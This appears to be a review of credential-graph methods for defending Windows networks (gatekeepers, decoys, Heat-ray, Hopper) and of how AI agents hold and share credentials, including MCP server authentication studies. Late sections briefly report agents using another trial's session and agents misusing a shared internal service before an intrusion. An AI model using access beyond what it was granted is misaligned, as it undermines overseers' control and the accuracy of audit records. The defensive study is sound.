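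So should a defender watch a gateway or a server? It depends on whether the intruder can see the monitoring. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, considers both cases for decoys, which are systems set up to catch intruders. In Ngo's model, an intruder who enters a decoy has failed. A "simple" attacker can't recognise decoys and picks one of the shortest paths at random, while a "competent" attacker recognises all of them and goes round. The defender chooses a set of positions B to make this total as small as possible:

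$$\sum_{i}\left(\varphi R^{B}_{i}+(1-\varphi)\frac{y^{B}_{i}}{y_{i}}\right)$$

The sum covers the points where an intruder might enter. For each entry point i, y is the number of shortest paths to the target, and yᴮ is the number of those paths that avoid the decoys. R is 1 if any route to the target still avoids the decoys and 0 otherwise. φ is the fraction of attackers who are competent.

If the intruder starts on one of the three laptops at random and wants a particular database, their chance of success is the result of Ngo's formula divided by three.

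| Position of the decoys | Simple attacker | Competent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One gateway | 1/2 | 1 |
| One server | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Both gateways | 0 | 0 |

A single decoy at the gateway works better against attackers who can't see it but is useless against those who can, so the gateway is the better choice overall only if fewer than a third of attackers are competent. With two decoys, the defender should cover both gateways because together they block every route, even though neither is a strict gatekeeper. Real monitoring is less reliable than Ngo's decoys because defenders can miss an intruder who passes through a system they are watching.

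Commercial software uses another definition. According to Ngo, SpecterOps has not published its full method, but a patent describes a score for each arrow that leads towards the most privileged systems. The score is the number of points that can reach the start of the arrow. Two open-source tools instead count the shortest paths that include each arrow, which is closer to Powell's measure.

The patent's score counts systems that can reach an arrow only by a long route, but it doesn't check whether they have another route to the target. In the office, with payroll as the target, the arrow from the accounts workstation to payroll scores highest because both the laptop and the file server can reach the workstation. The arrow from the laptop to the file server scores lowest because nothing leads to the laptop. Yet it is the only arrow whose removal would cut the laptop off from payroll. The score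 is better for finding where many routes converge than for protecting a target from one exposed machine.

### Choosing between several targets

Powell first tried the measure on the domain administrators' accounts, the most privileged in the network. Other systems could reach only 16 of the administrators' 35 live sessions, but about 230 systems had such access, which Powell considered too many to monitor effectively. Some of the 16 sessions had many systems one step away, but for most the exposure came from systems further back, so a defender who watched only the immediate neighbours would have missed much of it.

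Five systems near the middle of the largest cluster had similarly large numbers of incoming arrows, but the first formula identified only three of them as gatekeepers. The formula adds up the paths to every target, and those three led to more targets than the other two.

Powell illustrates the problem with two systems, one with 36 incoming arrows that leads to seven targets, and another with 132 incoming arrows that leads to only one. A rough estimate of their scores counts only the direct neighbours behind the incoming arrows, and assumes that each neighbour has a single shortest route to each target, which runs through the system being scored. The real scores also include systems further back and divide the credit when there are several shortest routes.

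| System | Incoming arrows | Targets | Sum over targets | Maximum over targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper under the first formula | 36 | 7 | 252 | 36 |
| Not a gatekeeper under the first formula | 132 | 1 | 132 | 132 |

The sum puts the system with 36 incoming arrows well ahead. But an intruder needs only one domain administrator's session, and having six more within reach adds very little. Powell therefore replaced the sum over targets with the maximum:

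$$b(v)_{t_{\max}}=\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{s}\frac{n^{v}_{st}}{g_{st}}$$

This formula scores a system separately for each target and keeps the highest score. The system with 132 incoming arrows now ranks first. On the full graph, the corrected formula found seven gatekeepers, including the two that the first formula left out, so defenders would have seven systems to watch closely instead of about 230.

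The correction makes sense when the targets are interchangeable, as domain administrators' sessions more or less are. It makes less sense for a payroll server and a research database, because an intruder who has one may still want the other, and a system on the way to both arguably deserves more attention. The maximum can also undercount. If sixty machines depend on a system to reach one session and sixty others depend on it to reach a second, the system scores 60, although 120 machines depend on it.

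Neither formula measures how useful a system is as a starting point for an intruder. A workstation one step from a domain administrator's session scores zero if no arrows lead into it, yet an intruder who enters it through a malicious email needs to steal only one credential to gain the highest privileges. Powell's search for escalators would find that workstation, so a defender needs lists of both gatekeepers and escalators.

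### Allowing for detection

So far, Powell's intruder is never caught. In the next version, defenders have a 10% chance of detecting the intruder at each new access, whether they notice the theft, the intruder's exploring or something else. Epidemiologists call this an SIR model, in which infected individuals can recover. Here, recovery means that defenders have found the intruder on a system, and Powell assumes that they then remove the intruder from the whole network at once.

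Powell says that the chance of detection is 18% after two steps and 24% after three. These figures match the chance of exactly one detection in two or three independent tries (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9²). Since the first detection ends the attack, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which is 19% after two steps and 27% after three. The gap grows on longer paths. At seven steps, the longest distance in the graph with live sessions, the two calculations give 37% and 52%.

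If defenders catch the intruder before the infection has spread as far as it can, Powell runs the simulation again from all the starting points, until it has finished once from each. Attacks from nearby systems finish more often than attacks from distant ones, so short paths to the target appear more often in the results. To get the same effect without running the simulation, Powell gives every arrow on a path of n steps this weight:

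$$w=p^{\,n-1}$$

If an arrow belongs to several paths, it keeps the highest of its weights. The paper doesn't define p, but it is presumably the chance of escaping detection at one step, or 0.9. The arrows on a one-step path would then have a weight of 1, those on a two-step path 0.9 and those on a three-step path 0.81, except where an arrow also belongs to a shorter path. The score uses these weights in place of the number of paths:

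$$b(v)_{t_{\max},w}=\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\sum_{s}\frac{w^{v}_{st}}{w_{st}}$$

The lower w is the total weight of the arrows on all the shortest paths from s to t, and the upper w is the same total for only the paths that pass through v.

According to Powell, this reduces the importance of systems far from the target. The reasoning is sound, because a system four steps out is useful only to an intruder who starts at least five steps out, and defenders will often catch that intruder before they reach the target. A system next to the target is useful to intruders starting from any distance.

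However, the printed formula doesn't have this effect when there is only one target. All the shortest paths from a given starting point have the same length and, under Powell's rule, the same total weight, so the weights cancel in the division. A starting point with a single route adds 1 to the score whether it is two steps from the target or six, just as it did without detection.

Powell's example has only one target, a mail server, so the printed formula would have given the same scores with or without detection. But the search found five gatekeepers without detection and two with a 10% chance of detection, using the same threshold for outliers. Powell's calculation must therefore have used the weights in some other way, perhaps by making distant starting points count for less. The result agrees with the reasoning about distance, but nobody could reproduce it from the formula alone.

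The drop from five gatekeepers to two also makes the effect look larger than it is. Powell notes that two of the original five were completely "blocked" by two others, meaning that an intruder on either blocked system would still have to get past a gatekeeper closer to the mail server. A defender would normally leave those two off the list, but Powell kept them to show how detection reduces the importance of distant systems. Without them, the drop is from three to two.

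Overlaps like this are a general problem with scoring each system separately. If two systems score highly because the same paths run through both, watching the second adds little. Choosing the best set of systems is much harder than ranking them. Ngo proves that placing a limited number of decoys against simple attackers is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. Ngo also proves a related hardness result for competent attackers.

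The 10% rate is chosen rather than measured. Powell says that it doesn't have to be especially accurate, and that defenders can raise it to concentrate on the target's immediate surroundings or lower it to look further out. Powell recommends this version for organisations that can watch only a few systems, and expects it to direct them to systems one or two steps from the target.

### Watching the gatekeepers

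Powell's main recommendation is to monitor gatekeepers closely. Defenders might track who logs in to them, which programs run on them and which outside connections they make. This monitoring produces a lot of false alarms, and a team covering hundreds of systems can't investigate every alarm properly. With only a short list of gatekeepers to monitor, it can look at each alarm more carefully.

Monitoring also leaves everyone's access unchanged. Removing arrows would be more certain, but Ngo points out that the organisation needs some permissions for its work, and that cutting every route to the most privileged systems may take more changes than the administrators have time to make. In the office, the backup account needs its rights on the payroll server to back up payroll.

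The list of gatekeepers goes out of date as quickly as the graph does. Powell suggests checking the network's general configuration periodically, but updating the graph daily or even hourly for gatekeepers.

Even an hourly update can miss a short session. Ngo describes a network in which a top administrator uses one machine regularly and another only when needed. A single snapshot would typically show only the route through the regular machine, but an intruder could wait near the second machine until the administrator logged in. Ngo found that the best decoy positions for one snapshot did poorly as the graph changed, and so chose positions that work well across many snapshots. That approach probably suits decoys better than monitoring, since moving a decoy takes more effort than changing a watch list.

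## How well have these measures been tested on company networks?

The best test of a measure would compare it with the path of an actual intruder, but none of the studies below does this for a ranking of machines or accounts. Most of them use a real network's records to calculate how far an intruder could get if every arrow in the credential graph worked. This is the weakest kind of evidence, though some of the networks are very large. A better test sends a simulated attacker through the graph and checks whether a measure predicts where it goes, but the results depend heavily on how the attacker behaves.

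### Removing permissions from a very large network

Ten years before Powell's paper, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) at Microsoft wanted to know how much damage credential chaining, which they called an "identity snowball attack", could do. In *Heat-ray*, they drew a graph of one large organisation with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups as points. They used lists of permissions and 8.5 days of login records from March 2007 to draw the arrows.

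Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those with a login during the period. From 981 of them, the arrows led to more than 1,000 other machines. The graph ignores when each login took place, because people tend to return to the same machines and an intruder can wait for them. This assumption is pessimistic, so they also tried an optimistic one, in which no login recurs and every credential disappears immediately after use. Even then, an intruder starting from a typical machine could enter more than 700 others within a day.

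Heat-ray is a program that proposes permissions to remove. It looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would split the graph into large separate parts, and it scores each arrow by the number of shortest paths that cross it. This score is close to the betweenness score Powell later used for gatekeepers, but it applies to arrows and treats every machine as a target. An administrator accepts or rejects the proposals, and the program learns which kinds of permission the organisation can do without.

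The first round of just 78 changes cut the number of sampled machines that led to more than 1,000 others from 981 to 453. Nine of the changes removed administrator rights from very large groups, and the other 69 dealt with automated scripts that logged in to many machines with one powerful account. Such a script leaves the same credential everywhere it runs, like the shared backup account in the invented office. After ten rounds, the number had fallen to 41, 96% below where it started.

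The authors also tried simpler rules that look only at a group's or account's immediate connections.

| Changes made | Sampled machines (of 1,000) that still led to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit where powerful accounts log in | 776 |
| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | 503 |
| Both simple rules | 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Applying the rule for groups removed rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 that Heat-ray chose, but achieved much less. This is good evidence that an arrow's position in the whole graph matters. However, the final figure comes from deleting arrows and recalculating. Dunagan and colleagues also judged the proposals by guidelines they had written themselves after working with administrators. They knew of no snowball attack on a large company's internal network, so they had no real attack route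 to compare with the graph.

### Limiting cached credentials and splitting accounts

In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) studied what would happen if each computer could cache only a few credentials, with permissions unchanged. They had nine months of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, covering 708 million logins by 11,362 users on 22,284 computers, but used only two ten-hour workdays for the experiment.

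Their graph links each user to every computer that the user logged in to. The measure is the size of the largest connected component, meaning the largest set of points that the links join together. A simple random model suggests how this should respond to a limit. If each of n computers holds d credentials, drawn at random from m users, a very large component appears once

$$\frac{d(d-1)\,n}{m} > 1$$

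About 9,000 of the roughly 10,000 computers in use each day had only one user, so the paper sets m at 10,000 and n at 1,000, to represent the computers with more than one user. The left side is then 0.6 when each computer holds three credentials and 1.2 when it holds four. The model therefore predicts that a limit of three credentials per computer would break the network into small pieces.

When Hagberg and colleagues limited only the number of credentials on each computer, the largest component shrank only gradually, because a few users had logged in to so many computers that they kept the network connected. Shrinking it to a tenth of its original size would have required a limit of two credentials per computer, which they thought impractical. They then also limited how many computers could hold any one user's credentials. On the first day, the largest component had 1,476 computers with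 both limits at five and 26 with both at three.

The second limit might be hard to enforce, according to the paper itself, but the experiment shows how much depends on widely used accounts. In the Los Alamos records, these accounts often belong to automated services for monitoring, configuration and backup.

But component size is a cruder measure than reach, because a large component may contain long chains that an intruder could not follow. The Los Alamos links have no direction, and they include ordinary logins that would not give an intruder the administrator rights that Powell's arrows require. Most of Powell's first graph was also one large component, yet an intruder could not get far on it.

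An organisation can also split accounts. In a study of a company with 5,863 users and 4,474 machines, Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, gave some users a second account and moved part of their access to it. Everyone could still do their work, but an intruder who stole one account would get only some of the access. The authors calculated reach by repeating this step until nothing changed:

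$$r_{t+1} = T(r_t + B\,r_t)$$

Here r lists the machines the intruder has entered after t steps, and B records how many users can access each pair of machines. T reduces any value above 1 to 1, so a machine counts only once no matter how many routes lead to it.

When an intruder started from five random machines, Chen and colleagues could cut the intruder's reach to about a third by moving 15% of the access to new accounts. The best method was to start with the machines that the most users could access. It did better than a more complex score based on the whole graph, but it also created the most new accounts. So Heat-ray's advantage over simple counts may not hold for every network or every kind of change.

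### Predicting simulated attackers

In *D2M*, Freitas, Wicker and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing a ranking, using 30 days of logins from each of three networks, two from Microsoft and one from Los Alamos. Login records don't show which credentials remained on each machine, so the researchers randomly assigned every machine one of four credential levels. They did this under a loose, a medium and a strict policy, with fewer powerful credentials under the stricter ones.

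The simulated attacker starts on a machine with the lowest credential level and tries to reach the domain controller, the server that decides who may log in where. The attacker collects credentials as it goes and can enter machines up to one level above its best credential. One version picks its next machine at random, while two others prefer well-connected machines. The vulnerability score is the proportion of attacks that succeed, averaged over many starting points and random assignments of credentials.

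| Network | Loose policy | Medium policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 100 machines | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0 |
| Microsoft, 2,039 machines | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Los Alamos, 14,813 machines | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Freitas and colleagues conclude that stricter policies generally make a network less vulnerable. The scores clearly support this only for the smallest network under the strictest policy, and in all three networks the medium policy did slightly worse than the loose one. Scores differed much more between networks than between policies. Los Alamos had by far the most connections per machine, and almost every attack there succeeded under every policy.

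The authors then compared five ways of choosing eight machines to monitor, and counted how often the attacker's next moves included one of them. Three methods used only the shape of the network, for example by choosing the machines with the most links. Two also used alerts from machines that the attacker had already entered. The most reliable method overall was AnomalyShield, which chooses the set of machines S with the highest value of

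$$AV(S)=\sum_{i\in S}u(i)\sum_{j\in N(i)}a(j)\,u(j)$$

In this formula, u measures how central a machine is, a is the strength of the alert on a machine, and N(i) is the set of machines linked to i. A machine therefore scores highly if it is central and its neighbours are central machines with alerts. On the Los Alamos network, this score predicted the attacker's moves much better than choosing random neighbours of machines with alerts, so a machine's position was useful for prediction.

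But the simulation made this easier than it would be in practice. The defender receives an alert from every machine the attacker enters, which the authors acknowledge is a strong assumption. They didn't know which machine was the domain controller, so they chose the one with the highest PageRank, a score that favours machines with many incoming logins. Because the target was well connected and the simulated attackers preferred well-connected machines, a ranking of central machines would do well partly because of how the simulation was set up. None of the five methods is the same as Powell's gatekeeper score.

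Chen and colleagues also tested their method on what they call actual attacks. According to their appendix, these took place on a testbed of nearly 2,000 virtual machines, where a script spread from each machine to four others every hour for eight hours. Their method would have limited the attack to about 10% of the machines by protecting fewer than 1.5% of the connections, while an older method, NetMelt, needed more than 5%. However, they tested both methods on a recording of the attack, which could not change course when it met a protected connection, whereas a human intruder would probably look for another way round.

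### Staged and actual intrusions

Records of actual intrusions are hard to get. Freitas and colleagues explain that successful attacks of this kind are fairly rare, investigators usually uncover only part of what happened, and companies often keep their reports private. Researchers can instead use red teams, security specialists who attack an organisation with its permission.

Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) tested Hopper, a program that tries to detect credential chaining, on 15 months of login records from the storage company Dropbox. The records included one red-team attack. Hopper looks for a series of logins in which someone uses another person's credentials and enters a machine that their own would not open. The records list each login separately, so Hopper has to infer which login led to the next. If the records don't make this clear, it measures how unusual the whole path is.

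The data covered 784 million logins between 2,327 machines. Dropbox knew of no actual intrusion of this kind, so the authors added 326 simulated ones, which ranged from fast-spreading ransomware to a quiet search for one important server. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), including the red team's, with about nine false alarms a day. An earlier program that looked for unusual individual logins found 156, with about as many false alarms.

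This supports the idea behind credential graphs, because following a path revealed far more than checking each login separately. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the path beforehand. The simulated attackers also mostly switched credentials to gain new access, which is the behavior Hopper looks for. Ho and colleagues point out that intruders may not need to switch credentials at companies where ordinary users already have broad access. Dropbox had tried to restrict access, so Hopper might do worse elsewhere.

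Some of the false alarms came from a few "gateway" machines that administrators use to reach important servers. When several administrators have recently logged in to such a machine, Hopper may be unable to identify which of them made the next login. These machines would probably have high gatekeeper scores, so following Powell's advice to watch gatekeepers may mean watching the machines whose login records are hardest to interpret.

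Hopper also excludes some routine automated logins. Before the analysis, Ho and colleagues removed about 30 combinations of account, source and destination that produced more than 16 million logins. They found that these logins came from routine jobs with very limited permissions, and Dropbox's security team approved the list. Still, Hopper would not detect an intruder who used one of those accounts to log in from its usual source to its usual destination.

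The more recent *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) used a public 58-day dataset from Los Alamos that identifies a red team's activity. When an alert comes in, a trained program examines the login graph within two steps of the suspicious activity and selects what to investigate next. A language model then explains the findings to a human analyst. On red-team events kept out of training, 91% of what the program flagged was the red team's work (precision), and it found 87% of that work (recall).

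These are good results on a staged intrusion in a real organisation, but they measure how well the program investigates after an alert. An auditor can't tell from them whether the red team used the machines with the widest reach or the highest gatekeeper scores. The alert requires more than 25 logins from one machine within ten seconds, a threshold that Vallabhaneni and colleagues chose to fit the red team's behaviour in the same dataset. An intruder who moved slowly from one machine to the next would not trigger it.

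### The limits of Powell's evidence

Powell's results all come from calculations or simulations on a single Windows network. The most encouraging result, that spreaders were unusually likely to lead to administrators' sessions, comes from comparing two parts of the same graph and wasn't checked against an intrusion. The model for spreaders assumes that theft always succeeds and goes unnoticed, so their scores are upper limits on an intruder's access.

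Another weakness is that the login records cover only seven days. Powell says the records should ideally cover a longer period than any session lasts. He also cites a 2017 study in which intruders went undetected for an average of 191 days. In that time, an intruder could come across many administrators' sessions that a week of records would miss. Heat-ray's assumption that people return to the same machines may be safer against an intruder who stays that long.

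Powell calls the numbers "of no interest to a general audience" because they are specific to one network. In Dunagan and colleagues' Heat-ray sample, for example, 98% of machines led to more than 1,000 others, whereas only about a tenth of Powell's systems held an administrator's live credentials at all. The two studies examined different networks and counted different kinds of login. Another organisation could use Powell's method, but it would have no reason to expect 56 spreaders or seven gatekeepers.

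### BloodHound and everyday use

To apply the method, an organisation first needs a graph of its own network. Heat-ray relied on data-collection systems that had taken several person-years to build. Since 2016, defenders have had BloodHound, a free program associated with SpecterOps. It maps the accounts, groups, machines and login sessions of a Windows network and shows the paths between them. Powell notes that BloodHound's database is already in the right form for building the graph of local administrators.

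Intruders can also use BloodHound, which Powell mentions as a way for them to find out where privileged administrators are logged in. Some intruders will therefore have the map that shortest-path measures assume they have. This gives defenders a practical reason to look for the same paths first, even without proof that a gatekeeper score predicts which path an intruder will choose.

Ho and colleagues group BloodHound with Heat-ray and D2M as ways to improve permissions and find high-risk machines before an attack. They consider this work useful but designed Hopper for the paths that remain when an organisation manages its permissions well.

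## Which credentials do AI agents hold, and how widely are they shared?

To add AI agents to a credential graph, an auditor first has to find out which login each agent uses. Organisations have established ways of giving accounts to employees, but they haven't settled on one for agents. An agent may have its own identity, share a service account with other agents, or use an employee's login. The choice affects how far an intruder can get by taking over a single agent, and whether anyone can tell afterwards which agent was taken over.

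### Whose name is in the log

If the office's pay assistant changes an employee's bank details, the payroll manager may want to know who was responsible. The payroll server's log records the login that made the change, so the answer depends on how the office set up the assistant.

| Arrangement | Name in the payroll server's log | What the log doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents share a service account | The shared account | Which agent made the change, and for whom |
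| The agent uses an employee's login | The employee | That an agent was involved |
| A tool server uses one login for all callers | The tool server's account | Which agent called the tool, and for whom |
| Each agent has its own identity | The agent | Whom the agent was working for, unless the token also names the user |

A shared service account usually takes the least work. The office creates one account, gives it every permission that any of its agents might need, and copies the credential to all of them.

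An agent that runs on an employee's computer can often use whatever the employee is logged in to. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that such an agent has no identity of its own and acts with the user's full authority. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) considers this worse than a service account, which at least shows that a program made the change, because no later log can separate the agent's actions from the person's.

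Other agents work through an MCP server that holds the credential, so the target system can check only the server's identity. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) calls this problem "caller identity confusion". Some servers require approval again when a new caller connects, but others reuse one approval for everyone. If the payroll manager approves the payroll tool in the morning, another agent that can connect to the same server may be able to use the manager's access in the afternoon. This doesn't require stealing a credential, so a graph that strictly followed Powell's rule for arrows would miss the route.

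The fourth arrangement gives the fullest record. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies it to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. In this design, every agent has its own service account. When an agent works for a user, a gateway exchanges the user's token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent. The payroll manager could then learn from a single log entry that the pay assistant changed the bank details and who had asked for it. (Two names may not be enough if several agents pass the work along.)

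Even with separate accounts, an investigator may struggle to follow a chain of events. One request to Kubernetes often triggers further actions by Kubernetes components, and the log lists these actions as separate entries. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) identifies the lack of context connecting these entries as the main difficulty in using the logs.

### What sharing does to an audit

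Sharing an account also expands what each agent can reach. Suppose ten agents each need two systems that the others don't. With separate accounts, an intruder who takes over one agent can open two systems. A shared account needs access to all twenty systems, so an intruder who takes over any agent can open them all.

An auditor would easily find that the shared account has too much access, but would have a harder time fixing it. The account's permissions don't show which of the ten agents needs which system, so removing a permission might break any of them. Logs would normally show what each agent had used, but these record only the account.

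The same gap makes intrusions difficult to investigate. The agent runtime may keep records, which an investigator can match to the payroll server's log by time. That works if only one agent was active, but not if several used the account in the same minute. Gateway machines at Dropbox caused a similar problem for Hopper. An agent's transcript is not reliable either. *Ring-0 by Default* warns that the agent's tools can modify the files that store the transcript.

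Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) write in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that agents on Kubernetes commonly share service accounts, and warn that an agent on a shared account can impersonate the others that use it. It is plausible that sharing is common, partly because Kubernetes creates a default service account in each section of a cluster, and programs in that section use it unless someone assigns them another.

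However, "common" isn't based on a count of real systems. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model draft about 1,700 possible threats from a technical description of multi-agent systems, and an expert then reviewed them. Their account explains well how impersonation could happen, but it can't show how many organisations are exposed to it.

Separate credentials help only if agents can't get hold of each other's. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested ways of confining an agent to one customer's data and gave each trial its own session. Some agents used another trial's session, and the log recorded their actions under that trial. As a result, one agent appeared to have obeyed a malicious instruction when it hadn't. The researchers could correct the record because each trial ran once and lasted only minutes. A company whose agents run all day would find this much harder. The paper concludes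 that a log based on credentials "attributes actions to whoever the credential names", and that most audit logs in everyday use do the same.

Agents have misused shared infrastructure in at least one serious case. In tests that led to a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, agents misused an internal service. OpenAI reports that it had given them a shared credential for that service.

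### How many organisations share accounts

The most direct figures come from a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association. The survey report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), found that 43% of organisations (about 98 responses) used shared or generic service accounts for agents and 31% (about 71) let agents operate under a human user's identity. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

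Of the respondents, 52% said that they used an application or workload identity (one that belongs to a running program), 36% gave agents dedicated identities, and 12% were unsure. The five figures add up to 174% because respondents could give more than one answer. They are shares of organisations, not agents, so an organisation with a hundred agents would count towards the 43% even if only two of them shared an account. The survey therefore can't establish the claim in one of the report's headings that most agents borrow an identity.

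Answers to a different question in the survey suggest that shared accounts are widespread but seldom the main arrangement. When asked how an agent's access is typically determined, 11% of respondents chose a shared or generic account, while 25% chose predefined rules, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, and 18% the agent's own permissions. The two questions measure slightly different things, since an agent could log in with a shared account while separate rules limit what it may do.

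The 52% with workload identities may include some sharing too. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that identities in SPIFFE, a common standard for identifying workloads, describe the program but not agent-specific attributes. If one program runs ten agents, all ten may have the same identity. An auditor would need to check how many agents use each identity as well as its type.

In the survey, 32% of organisations said they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The survey's best-known result on attribution, given in its summary, is that the other 68% cannot clearly distinguish them, but this group presumably includes some that could do so fairly clearly. While 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever started it, only 25% agreed strongly. Many organisations can probably reconstruct what happened in some cases but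 couldn't rely on doing so.

Baron suggests that shared accounts may be a practical shortcut. Half of respondents said that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes at least a day, including 27% who estimated four days or more. An organisation with dozens of agents could save weeks of work by reusing an account.

Two other surveys suggest that an auditor would have trouble even before looking at shared accounts. In February, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata Identity, another identity company, commissioned that survey. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about, and an auditor can't include unknown agents in a graph, whichever accounts they use.

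Huang and colleagues analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP servers rather than relying on organisations' self-reports. They also ran some of the tools to see whether they worked without fresh authorization. They classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure and 2,554 as secure, leaving 737 in neither group. Among the classified servers, about 53% were insecure.

The "insecure" category includes problems other than shared logins. It has 1,279 servers that made no authorization checks, 242 that checked once and stored the result for later calls, and 1,639 whose checks relied on temporary memory or were incomplete, with some servers in more than one group. Only the 242 clearly match the example of the payroll manager's approval, though many of the 1,639 may behave similarly. Most of the projects were obscure, with 85% having no more than about 50 stars on GitHub. The study shows that developers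 often write servers that can't tell callers apart, but it doesn't measure how many companies run them.

### Authentication on remote MCP servers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied running servers instead of source code. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each the opening message of an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 replied as a live MCP server should. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found one mistake.

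| What the server requires from a caller | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Under the OAuth standard, a user logs in and approves a program's access, and the program receives a token. The server can use the token to connect each request to a user. A fixed key shows only that the caller has the key, so the server can't tell apart ten agents that share it. A server that requires no credentials can't identify its callers.

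Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the first row is less alarming than it looks. But one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers.

For detailed testing, the researchers chose OAuth servers that let new client programs register automatically. Of 1,118 such servers, 119 remained after they removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test. They observed the login process, sent altered requests to see whether the servers would refuse them, and confirmed each suspected flaw by hand. All 119 had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. The most common, found on 115 servers, was accepting new client programs without enough checks. Many flaws could let an attacker take over a user's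 account.

The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers and are not a random sample, so they don't show that every MCP server is flawed. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, which may well be better protected. They also found servers only through public search engines, so the study provides little evidence about tool servers inside company networks, where many of an organisation's agents probably work.

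The study mainly measured how callers log in to an MCP server. A server could identify every caller correctly and still use one database account for all of them. But 81 of the 119 servers also obtained authorization from another service on the user's behalf. This can keep users separate in that service's logs, because each request can carry a token for a particular user. However, one server may hold tokens for many people, and an intruder who took it over might be able to use them all.

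### Where credentials remain and for how long

Agents' credentials can remain in several places, some of which have no close equivalent on an ordinary workstation.

Kubernetes gives a program its service account token as a file that the program can read. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the risks for agents, since an intruder who controls an agent may be able to read the file too. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends leaving the token out wherever a program doesn't need it, especially in the isolated environments where agents run code.

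Credentials can also be in the code and instructions that an organisation downloads for its agents. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) studied skills, which are packages that give an agent a new ability, and found 1,708 security issues in 520 of them. Debug logging caused 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. A developer may have a program print login details to check that the login works. In an ordinary program, the details would appear on a screen or in a log file, but agent frameworks add printed output to the model's context, so the credential becomes part of the conversation. Chen and Zhang found that 89.6% of the leaked credentials were immediately usable.

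Some developers had written credentials directly into a skill. After Chen and Zhang reported these cases, 91.6% were fixed, but people often distribute skills by making their own copies. Fixing the original doesn't remove the credential from those copies, so the owner also has to cancel the credential.

Huang and colleagues found that MCP servers also keep credentials and approvals, either in stored files or in memory while they run, so an auditor has to check the server as well as the agent.

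There is less evidence on how long agents' credentials stay valid. The closest is Baron's question about how often organisations replace them.

| How often agents' credentials change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Continuously or for each use | 20% |
| Daily or weekly | 17% |
| Monthly or less often | 21% |
| Rarely or never | 9% |
| Unsure | 33% |

At least 30% of respondents therefore left credentials in place for about a month or longer. A stolen credential could work for that whole period unless somebody noticed the theft and cancelled the credential.

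Cancelling a credential is easier when only one agent uses it. In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations said they would disable an agent's identity to limit its access, but disabling a shared account would also stop every other agent that depends on it. Shutting down the environment where the agent runs, which 42% chose, can stop one agent without affecting the rest, but a credential that an intruder has already copied may still work elsewhere.

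## Has anyone mapped credential paths through AI agents?

Several security companies now include AI agents in their graphs of who can access what. The best-documented example is a BloodHound extension for Microsoft's agent platforms, which SpecterOps announced in July 2026. It can show that an employee can reach systems through an agent that they cannot open directly. However, nobody appears to have published Powell's measures of reach, escalation liability or gatekeepers for a fleet of agents.

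### Agents on the BloodHound graph

SpecterOps sells the extension as part of BloodHound Enterprise. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), by the company's head of research and development, gives the fullest description. The launch announcement, *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026), describes the extension as still in preview.

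It covers four Microsoft products. Entra, Microsoft's cloud service for identities and logins, has an Agent ID feature that gives agents their own identities. Business users build agents in Copilot Studio, developers build them on Azure AI Foundry, and Power Automate runs automated workflows.

| Product | Points on the graph | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Blueprints, their local representatives ("blueprint principals"), agent identities | Who owns or administers each one; which identities belong to a blueprint; which Entra account matches an agent identity |
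| Copilot Studio | Agents, their owners and users | Who may use an agent; whose login it acts with; which connections and workflows it uses |
| Power Automate | Workflows, connections | Which workflow starts another; which connections a workflow uses |
| Azure AI Foundry | Projects | Who has a role covering the whole Foundry account |

A blueprint is a template from which an organisation creates agent identities, and a connection links an agent or workflow to another service, often with a stored login. The arrow from an agent identity to its Entra account matters most for finding long paths, because BloodHound already mapped those accounts and the cloud resources they can access. A path that reaches an agent can therefore continue through the agent's account to those resources.

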